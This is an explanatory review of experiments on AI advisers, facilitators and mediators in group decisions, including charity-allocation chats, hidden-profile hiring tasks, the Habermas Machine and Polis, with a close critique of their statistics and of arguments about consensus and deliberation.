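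Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of those who consulted the coach about an offer changed it afterwards, and when they asked about accepting or rejecting one, they kept to their original decision 96% of the time. The advice players rejected in this game was mostly good, because the chips had fixed values and the AI had exact information about what its user wanted. A sharing rule has no such values, so a member who edits the AI's proposal may be correcting a mistake about what they care about. Editing or ignoring advice could also block an AI's attempts to steer members, but Zhu and colleagues could not test this because their AI always aimed to increase its user's gains.

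Players also couldn't see who was using AI. Delegates that members have to declare might gain less, because they tend to get lower offers. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. Many members would probably let the deadline pass, since fewer than one in ten Habermolt users ever changed an opinion, though they could do so at any time.

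## Does a facilitator that seems neutral leave the decision alone?

An adviser or a delegate works for one member, so the others can guess whose interests it serves. A facilitator works for the whole group, and members who see no sign of a preference may assume that it doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption can be wrong even when the AI follows its instructions. In the most direct experiment, one charity received less from groups with an AI facilitator than from groups without one, although the AI was told not to introduce ideas of its own. The statistical evidence for that effect is weaker than it first appears. In another experiment, AI facilitators helped more groups choose the best job candidate, mainly by getting more groups to agree.

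### Dividing real money

Parisi and colleagues asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first chose their own percentages, then discussed them in a text chat for five minutes, then chose again. The group's result was the average of its members' final choices, and groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

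The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all small, fast models, as facilitators. Their instructions told them only to help the group move towards an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used Gemini throughout and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised members' views and pointed out where they overlapped. The other watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a short question or prompt. Every group experienced all three conditions in random order.

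To score agreement, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D₁ / D₂

Alpha (α) is 1 − D₁/D₂, where D₁ is the average squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity and D₂ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures. The score is 25 + 75α, with a minimum of 0, so identical choices score 100. In one chat, members started from 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30. D₁ is 111 and D₂ is 337.5, so alpha is 0.67 and the score is 75.

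This score can mislead when members prefer nearly equal shares. Three people who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0, although they differ by only one percentage point. But simpler distance measures also showed only small differences between the conditions, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the results.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
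| Agreement before discussion | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Gain in agreement | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from members per round | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| AI's share of all words | – | 59% | 48% |
| Inequality (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in share for Global Fund for Women | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement, but there was little room for it to rise because at least half of the discussions without an AI ended in perfect agreement. The participants were also strangers with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show whether a facilitator would help people who could lose money, such as the housing committee.

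### Did the facilitators move the money?

The clearest shift was in the Global Fund for Women's share, which was smaller under both facilitators. If every round had carried equal weight, the two shifts together would have cost the fund only about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study distributed.

Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, not in each charity's share. Testing nine charities under two facilitators makes 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. But the reported p-value is below 0.001, which is low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

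More seriously, Parisi and colleagues don't state whether their t-test, which assumes independent observations, counted people or groups. Each group discussed each charity once, so only about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women in each condition. Members who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same figure, and three identical figures carry no more information than one. If the test counted people and every group agreed completely, a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06 when counting groups instead. The exact p-value may be far below 0.001, in which case the result would still be significant whichever unit they used.

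Both facilitators appeared to reduce the same charity's share, but these results are not independent, because both facilitators were compared with the same set of groups that had no AI. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share even if neither had.

The first study adds little evidence of steering. Its groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without an AI did, but the latter weren't part of that study. They must have come from the second study, which recruited its participants separately. Steering is a plausible explanation for the results, and a new experiment could settle whether the shift is real if the Global Fund for Women were named in advance as the charity to test.

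### How a summary can become an anchor

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating unusual proposals. If one member suggests an extreme split and the facilitator includes it in a summary, the others see it twice, the second time from a participant with no apparent stake, so it looks like a serious option. It also becomes an anchor, a starting number from which people tend to adjust too little, so the group ends up closer to the extreme split than it otherwise would have.

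One of the chats with Gemini shows how this might happen. The first member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. The second also preferred the animal charities but gave no figures. The third had chosen 50/50/0 and was willing to change. After the facilitator repeated both sets of figures, the first member said 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. The facilitator then described 50/50/0 as that member's suggestion, put it to the group and asked the members one by one to confirm it. It mentioned this split in five of its seven messages, and everyone accepted the split.

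The group might have reached the same result without the facilitator, since all three members favoured the animal charities. The facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, and nobody did. But it clearly turned a passing concession into a formal proposal.

A facilitator can also shift a proposal by making a mistake. In a chat with GPT-5 mini, one member asked for 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% for each of the other two. The member later wrote "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest, but the AI recorded 40% for the rainforest. When it averaged the three members' figures, it proposed 21% for the rainforest instead of 14%, and took the seven points from humanitarian aid to Sudan. Time ran out before anyone could respond. The same facilitator had also set the agenda by listing three ready-made splits before anyone had stated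 a preference, and two members answered by naming one of them.

Several findings fit the anchoring explanation poorly. The problem-spotting facilitator mostly asked questions, yet the charity lost more under it than under the summarising one, though that difference could be due to chance. Repeating extreme proposals would also lower a charity's average share only if most of those proposals were low. Parisi and colleagues observed larger shifts for charities whose shares varied more among groups without an AI, and suggested that unusual proposals were more common for those charities. But averages are less precise when the figures vary more, so chance would produce the same pattern.

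Another possibility is that asking for reasons hurts causes that are harder to picture. The problem-spotting facilitator flagged quick or unexplained agreement 636 times, more than any other problem. In a group without an AI, one member called the women's charity "too vague for me". If members struggle to say what a charity does, a request for reasons could count against it. This is a conjecture, but an experiment could test both explanations. Some facilitators would repeat a randomly chosen member's proposal, others would ask for reasons without repeating any figures, and researchers would compare the resulting splits.

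Summaries can also leave out unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of large collections of opinions represented minority views less well than other views, across all the models and topics it examined. This is compatible with the anchoring explanation, because one dissenter in a group of three is a third of the group and easy to mention, whereas a summary of thousands of comments has to omit most of them. The omission matters even more when the AI writes a statement for the whole group to adopt.

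### Would a human facilitator steer less?

Parisi and colleagues used no human facilitators, reasoning that five-minute meetings rarely have one, so their results can't show whether an AI steers a group more or less than a person would. Experiments with human moderators suggest that people can steer groups a great deal.

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) let 107 politics students hold a binding vote on the requirements of their own course. The students first discussed the options in groups of about five. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others argued for one option. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for one short paper plus a final paper instead of three short papers. Moderators who argued for that option raised its support by about 20 percentage points. In a second vote, on exams, support shifted by about the same amount when moderators backed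 the less popular option.

These moderators openly took a side, so the 20 points can't be compared directly with the 5.5 points under an AI told to stay neutral. But human facilitators can also have views without campaigning for them. Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys (2020), in *Three Facets of Political Inequality*, recorded the views of discussion leaders before 188 meetings about a charter of public services in Kampala and found that these views strongly influenced what the meetings decided. Spada and Vreeland also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes.

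An AI facilitator may therefore steer any one meeting less than a human with strong opinions would. But as with private advice, small effects can add up if one model runs many meetings and pushes them all the same way. With many human facilitators, the effects of their different opinions partly cancel out.

### Feeling included and being included

When participants in the charity experiment explained why they preferred a particular round, many credited the AI with including everyone. Parisi and colleagues counted 90 such comments about the facilitator that summarised and 106 about the one that asked questions. People who preferred having no facilitator didn't mention inclusion. But participants contributed no more equally with an AI in the conversation, and they sent slightly fewer messages. The researchers call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

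The evidence that people felt more included is mixed. Right after each round, members rated how heard they had felt, and the ratings were no higher with an AI. In the comments, some people explained why they liked a facilitator, but this doesn't show that the average member felt more included. The preference for facilitators was statistically significant, but two of the three conditions had one, so people who chose at random would have picked a condition with an AI two thirds of the time. Many participants were happy without one, and in 239 comments, participants praised how well the group had agreed by itself.

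Parisi and colleagues also conclude that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. But the questionnaires measured only satisfaction, feeling heard and willingness to use such a tool. They did not measure trust or whether the facilitator seemed neutral. A reasonable guess is that participants saw the AI as neutral, since it presented itself as a helper without a view.

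*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which participation changed but members' feelings did not. In it, 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event, and each member knew only some of the relevant facts. Groups had either no help, a single message asking members to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with no help.

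The AI probably achieved this by calling on people. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated the reminder, but one felt "singled out". Members of these groups were no more likely than others to say they could contribute or influence the decision. A group that wants to know whether its AI makes discussions more equal should count contributions as well as ask how people feel.

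Even equal contributions don't guarantee equal influence. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but they didn't choose the best city more often. They chose it 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for groups with no help, and the differences could be due to chance. In 63% of the AI's groups, the facts mentioned favoured the best city under the researchers' simple scoring of good and bad points. Since only 23% of the AI's groups chose that city, most of the groups whose facts favoured it must have chosen another. Each member's own facts had initially favoured the same wrong city, and groups gave more weight to facts about that city than to facts about the best one.

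### When the AI doesn't know the right answer

A more adaptive facilitator seems to have done better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task in which they had to hire one of three academics. Each candidate had ten ratings, such as "exceptional" for teaching. All three members saw four of these ratings, and each also saw two that no other member could see. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

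Two AI steps controlled the facilitator. Whenever someone posted a message, an evaluator read the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

- A summary scored higher when people discussed several things at once or lost track of what they had covered.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had gone quiet.
- A devil's advocate message, which argues against the group's favourite, scored higher when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives.

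If the highest score was above 70, a generator wrote that message in fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the updated conversation. Both steps used GPT-5. The AI had information about what the ratings measured but not the ratings themselves, so it could ask about a candidate's teaching without having the answer.

Some groups had one AI facilitator that wrote to everyone, while others had a private one for each member. In both cases, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without an AI. But Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The table therefore separates agreement from accuracy. Its first row gives the published counts, and the other two are calculated from the published odds ratios for a unanimous vote and their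 confidence intervals.

| Result of the vote | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The AI mainly led more groups to agree. Among unanimous groups, 65% chose the right candidate without an AI, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. With an AI, more groups agreed on the right candidate, and slightly more agreed on a wrong one. We don't know how the split groups would have decided by majority vote, so the improvement might be smaller for a committee that doesn't need unanimity.

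Better information explains little of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had enough information to identify the best candidate by the end of the discussion. All three members did in 15 groups without an AI, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one. If groups with an AI had been right as often as groups without one that had the same number of informed members, the success rate would have been about 32% with private facilitators and 36% with a shared one. Some of these comparisons rest on very few groups, but they suggest that the AI mostly helped groups reach a common vote based on what somebody already knew.

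This may also explain why Alsobay and colleagues found no improvement. About 90% of their groups were unanimous, so a facilitator had little disagreement to resolve. Their task was also harder, because all five members started by favouring the same wrong city. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one person supported the right one from the start. Córdova and colleagues credit their facilitator's design for its success, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and group sizes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the design.

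### Why a choice of values is different

The instructions for the hiring task defined what "best" meant, so disclosing all the ratings would favour the same person whichever candidate the AI might have preferred. The choice of a sharing rule has no correct answer, so members of the housing committee can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether headcount or need should matter more.

A facilitator can help with the factual part of that decision, for instance by asking the treasurer for a missing figure. The devil's advocate step is riskier. In the hiring task, the AI was told to pick a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for it. If the committee were leaning towards equal shares, the AI would have to choose whether to defend the headcount rule or the need rule. The rule it picked would gain an extra advocate, and the committee would have no final count of exceptional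 ratings by which to spot a poor choice.

Agreement is also a less clear sign of success when a group is choosing a rule. Members who agree on the best job candidate have solved the problem they were given. But if two reluctant members of the committee accept equal shares because the AI keeps asking whether everyone is comfortable, the group has a unanimous rule that those two may regret. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would be useful when there is no correct answer.

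### Common ground or missing views?

A facilitator that looks for common ground may push a one-sided group further in the direction it already leans. Discussion among people with similar views often has this effect, which is known as group polarisation. Members hear more arguments for the view they share than against it, and some adjust their opinions to fit in. A summary of common ground could strengthen both influences by repeating the shared arguments and showing everyone what the majority thinks.

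*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) tested an alternative with 16 master's students in four groups. Each group discussed two Dutch climate policies in separate sessions, one requiring home improvements such as insulation and the other expanding offshore wind power. In one session, an AI summarised common ground and suggested compromises. In the other, an AI used profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people to find a viewpoint missing from the discussion, then argued for it with evidence. Both AIs spoke after every two and a half minutes of chat.

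With the AI that looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had initially leaned. With the AI that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. Students rated the second AI higher for bringing in new arguments (5.2 compared with 4.0). They also found it somewhat easier to disagree with the dominant view when that AI took part, but this difference was smaller.

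With only four groups, these results are little more than an illustration, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive. The groups' starting opinions also differed between the two sessions, and groups that start near the end of a scale have more room to move back than to go further. No group discussed a policy without an AI, so it is unclear whether the common-ground facilitator caused the polarisation or failed to prevent it. The students also didn't have to make a joint decision.

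An AI that adds missing views also influences the group. It chooses which of many missing views to raise, and its arguments tend to move a one-sided group towards the middle. That may be welcome if members have overlooked tenants who can't attend the meeting, but the middle isn't automatically fairer. If all five members of the housing committee have good reasons to reject the headcount rule, an AI that keeps arguing for it is no more neutral than one that keeps repeating what they agree on.

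## Does a consensus statement written by AI express the group's view?

An AI mediator words the group's decision, a task that a facilitator leaves to the members. In experiments with one such mediator, the Habermas Machine, groups preferred its statements slightly more often than those of human volunteers, and members' opinions moved closer together afterwards. But members can accept the same sentence for different reasons, or only because nobody showed them a better one. The experiments also don't show how much of the change in opinion came from the AI and how much from the procedure around it.

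### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement through reasoned argument. Members of a group never talk to one another. Each deals only with the mediator, as in "caucus mediation", where a human mediator meets the parties separately before making a proposal. For each question, the process has seven steps:

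1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging from what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements to show the group.
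5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the system counts their real votes in the same way.
6. Members write critiques of the winner. The AI uses them to draft revised statements, again with simulated elections, and members rank the revisions.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings.

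The simulated election is the main difference from asking a chatbot for a summary. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports that the election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. The model that predicts rankings was small even for its time, but the paper says it outperformed a much larger general-purpose model because it had learned from people's actual choices.

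### A small simulated election

Suppose the five members of the housing committee have written their opinions, and the AI has drafted three statements. "Equal" gives every project the same share but keeps a small reserve for emergencies. "Headcount" divides the fund by the number of residents served, with a guaranteed minimum for each project. "Need" lets a panel assess each project's needs every year. The members would rank them as follows.

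| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equal | Headcount | Need |
| Ben | Equal | Headcount | Need |
| Carla | Headcount | Equal | Need |
| Dev | Need | Headcount | Equal |
| Eva | Need | Equal | Headcount |

Equal beats Headcount 3–2, with the votes of Ana, Ben and Eva. It also beats Need 3–2, with the votes of Ana, Ben and Carla, so Equal wins.

Now suppose Eva wrote at length about need and hardly mentioned the alternatives. The model correctly predicts her first choice but reverses her second and third. Headcount then beats Equal 3–2, with the votes of Carla, Dev and Eva, and still beats Need 3–2, so it replaces Equal as the winner.

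The members' own votes can correct this mistake, but only if they see both statements. If the system shows them Headcount and Need, they will choose Headcount without knowing that a majority would have preferred Equal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. It suggests letting members see and correct the predictions.

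The system counts votes with the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. If the results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest victory. Near-copies of a statement also don't split the vote, whereas in an ordinary election, two almost identical versions of Need could divide its supporters and let Equal win. This helps when one model writes all the candidates, since many of them will be alike. It can't help if all 16 leave out the same idea, and the system did nothing to make the candidates diverse except prevent exact duplicates.

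### Comparison with human mediators

Of the 5,734 people who took part in the research, only 439 compared the AI with human mediators. They were in 75 groups of six, and one randomly chosen person in each group acted as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the AI and one from the mediator, without a round of critiques, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

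Members endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for their greater length (126 words on average, compared with 105). A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. In the paper's summary, Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements were perceived as fairer, but the panel's ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

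The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better than the AI. Tessler and colleagues consider the AI's speed more important than its small advantage, since it wrote a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether people favoured the revision simply because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then judge revisions by two versions of the AI, only one of which was given the critiques. Groups ranked that version's revisions higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

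### Did the AI change people's minds, or did the procedure?

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether members' own opinions moved closer together. Their index is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, one that splits 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The index rose by about eight points on average after AI mediation. When one member of a group of five switches to the majority side, the index rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

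Reading other people's views did not have this effect by itself. In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions instead of statements written for the group, and the index did not change.

The mediator may not have to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from the mediation procedure rather than anything distinctive about the AI. That seems likely, but members of those groups had also read the AI's statement, which could have influenced them even though it lost. A cleaner test would give some groups only human-written statements and others only AI-written ones.

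Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a majority has more members who could switch sides.

One possible cause of the shift towards the majority is that the AI's statements favoured it. Tessler and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the statements each group saw were on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups that saw more of them did not reliably move further towards the majority. This counts against simple steering by the AI, though not decisively, because the measure was imprecise. A language model placed each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and the positions it gave people's written opinions explained only 41%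 of the variation in their ratings of the same question, so the test could have missed a weak relationship.

Conformity might also explain the convergence, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge, even though they could also see where the majority stood. Perhaps it matters that members judge a statement written on the group's behalf, because someone who ranks several versions of "we believe" has already begun to consider which shared position they could accept. If so, a human mediator or a well-designed form could have much the same effect, and the AI's main contribution would be to make the procedure cheap enough to use often.

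### How much weight did minorities get?

The same line between agreement and disagreement gives a rough measure of how far each statement leaned towards the minority. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to that share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. For example, if the majority's opinions average 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the minority's average 20, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 63, and 0.36 puts it at about 58.

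Tessler and colleagues explain that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes the objections into account. The result is evidence that the machine doesn't simply ignore dissenters. But the measure only captures which way a text leans, and a statement can lean towards the minority by softening its language without including any of the minority's reasons. Results from small groups also don't show what would happen in a large consultation, where AI summaries have been found to neglect minority views.

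### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mistakenly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample. The 200 recruits met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The sessions did not include the expert testimony or fact-finding that a real citizens' assembly normally would.

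Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
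| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

The same AI mediated every group, so any bias it had could have moved them all in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues found no reliable link between how often the AI's statements favoured a position and how many people moved towards it. They conclude that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it relies on the same noisy measure of which position a text favours.

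No comparable groups discussed these nine questions without the AI or with a different model, so we can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about prisons or asylum for 15 minutes. All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the position as worded, so the process may have made people more willing to agree in general. Giving half the groups the opposite wording would test this.

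### Do statements win agreement by being vague?

Independent replications of these experiments with human groups are hard to find, but other researchers have reanalysed the data and built related systems. Some of this work bears on the suspicion that an AI trained to win endorsement will learn to write platitudes.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would disagree about what a statement means in practice. In their method, a varied panel judges whether the statement permits each of a set of specific cases. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the case scores 4x(1 − x), and the statement's ambiguity is the average score over all cases. Suppose the statement is "Shares should reflect need", and the case is extra money for a project whose disabled residents have average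 incomes. The case scores 1, the maximum, if the panel splits evenly, and 0.36 if nine in ten say the statement permits it.

Dong and colleagues applied this to Habermas Machine statements on eight topics, using only groups that had disagreed at the start. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vague wording apparently weakened support without winning over opponents.

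However, the panel consisted of AI-simulated people. In a test on 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of real people, and Dong and colleagues did not compare its scores with real people's for the Habermas Machine's statements. The machine had also chosen these statements for their predicted appeal, which could hide an advantage that vague wording gave them at an earlier stage.

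*Habermolt*, whose AI delegates write and rank statements for their users, suggests a different answer. Its developers compared ten ways of producing a joint statement on ten discussions from the platform. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the users, compared with a plain AI summary, and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table shows results for the platform's own method, which ranks the delegates' statements with the Schulze method, and for a summary by an AI told to be specific.

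| Measure and judge | Platform's method | "Be specific" summary |
|---|---|---|
| Represents users better than the plain summary (GPT-5.4 mini) | 62% | 26% |
| Represents users better than the plain summary (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 93% | 87% |
| Can be acted on, from 1 to 5 (GPT-5.4 mini) | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Can be acted on, from 1 to 5 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.5 | 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that making a statement more useful makes it less representative, because naming an actor or a deadline takes a position that some users will reject. No people rated the statements. Of the two automated judges, one gave scores that strongly support this trade-off, but the other scored the specific summary as almost as representative as the statement from the platform's method, so the trade-off may be much smaller than it appears.

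A statement can also be precise and still leave the main disagreement unresolved. "No project should lose more than half its funding in one year" is easy to apply, and supporters of all three sharing rules could endorse it, but it doesn't settle which rule to use.

### Is endorsement enough?

Critics of the Habermas Machine object mainly to its goal of winning endorsement, because people can endorse a statement without sharing a reason for the rule it proposes. Suppose Ana and Dev both endorse the Headcount statement. At a meeting, Dev could have asked Ana why a project for ten disabled residents should get less than one for forty residents with fewer needs. Ana would have had to answer, or admit that she couldn't. With the machine, Dev sends the objection to the mediator, which may add a clause about a guaranteed minimum. Dev accepts the new wording, but Ana never has to justify the rule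 to someone who may lose money under it.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas never held that discussion should be organised to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly argues that people should be able to form and revise their preferences by debating one another, whereas the machine collects their preferences and looks for the text that best satisfies them. It also always produces a winning statement, so a discussion can't end with members discovering that their positions are irreconcilable.

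Palomo Hernández adds that the design reflects its makers' values. An AI generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any that might provoke offensive comments, so they decided what people could discuss. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it applies less to the machine, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, because another organisation could use the machine on questions its own members had chosen.

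Another criticism in the article is that the machine is utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, but that describes a 2022 predecessor, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version counts rankings instead. The broader point still holds, because any counting rule favours some outcomes over others. Suppose four members would rate statement S at 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement T at 5. S has the higher average, 5.8 compared with 5, and also wins a ranked vote 4–1. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would choose T. Using rankings stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it doesn't protect the fifth member.

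In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that a process in which people never meet should not be called deliberation. Disagreeing in person can help people understand and respect one another, and Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether members' attitudes to each other changed. Sætra also worries that people who believe an AI is neutral will examine its statements less critically. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) go further and reject the idea that democracy's problems call for a technological solution.

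### The defence: participation, quality and equality

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* responds to Sætra by name. Its main argument also applies to Volpe and Palomo Hernández, though it doesn't answer them directly because an earlier version appeared in August 2025, before their articles. The argument builds on the political scientist James Fishkin's view that democratic procedures struggle to combine wide participation, careful deliberation and an equal say for everyone. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but requires no discussion. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal chance to discuss a question carefully, but it includes few people. An AI mediator might let many more people deliberate on equal terms.

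A thousand residents choosing a rule can't all question one another, so the machine should be compared with the realistic alternatives, a survey or a referendum. Residents deliberate more by reading a draft, objecting to it and seeing a revision than they would in either of those. The argument is much weaker for the housing committee, whose five members can meet in a room. If they used the machine, they would give up a real exchange of reasons to save perhaps an hour.

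The claim that this approach works for large groups is also untested, because the experiments used groups of five at most. The later paper acknowledges that a system built to win endorsement from thousands of people might write short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether such a statement reflected what everyone had written. It proposes working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. Members could inspect the statements at every stage.

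Working in stages could lose minority views, however. If 100 of the thousand people share an objection and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. If the AI leaves out objections raised by only one person at a table, this one disappears at the first stage. The same 100 people seated together would fill ten tables, and their objection would easily reach the next stage, so whoever assigns the seats would influence the result.

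The paper argues that common ground doesn't require everyone to hold the same view. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people should treat it as a proposal to criticise or reject, not as a binding policy. That answers the complaint that AI closes a debate for good, but only if the group treats the statement that way. A committee that wants to finish quickly may adopt it without discussion.

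The paper acknowledges that a process without direct contact may do less to build trust and empathy, and leaves open whether this affects the quality and acceptance of a decision. In surveys after the experiments, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and very few felt pressure to adopt a view. These answers suggest that participants found the process acceptable, but they don't show that participants had heard a good answer to their objections, which is what the critics say is missing.

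Members could at least demand to know where the wording came from. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and letting people challenge it, but has not tested this with groups.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Two other designs do not require a single text. Polis, an online platform for large consultations, asks people to submit short statements and vote on other people's. It then groups participants who vote alike. This shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

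The four Polis consultations that Dong and colleagues studied each had two main groups, so the researchers scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it less. Suppose 80 of the cooperative's residents are in group A and 20 are in group B, and they vote on two statements.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the fund by headcount | 90% | 30% | 78% | 30% |
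| Guarantee every project a minimum | 65% | 60% | 64% | 60% |

The headcount statement has more supporters in total, but the guaranteed minimum, which a majority of each group supports, gets a higher score. Using this score is a value judgement, because it gives the 20 people in group B as much power to lower a statement's score as the 80 in group A.

Dong and colleagues found no stable tendency for ambiguous statements to attract broader support in any of the four consultations, which is consistent with the Habermas Machine results. One consultation was about ride-hailing services in Taiwan and contributed to later legislation. The other three were part of Austria's citizens' assembly on climate.

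Participants write the statements in Polis, so an AI has less opportunity to slant the wording. But a vote on a one-sentence statement doesn't show why someone agrees. Polis also produces a map of opinion rather than a rule that a committee can adopt, so people still have to turn the popular statements into a proposal.

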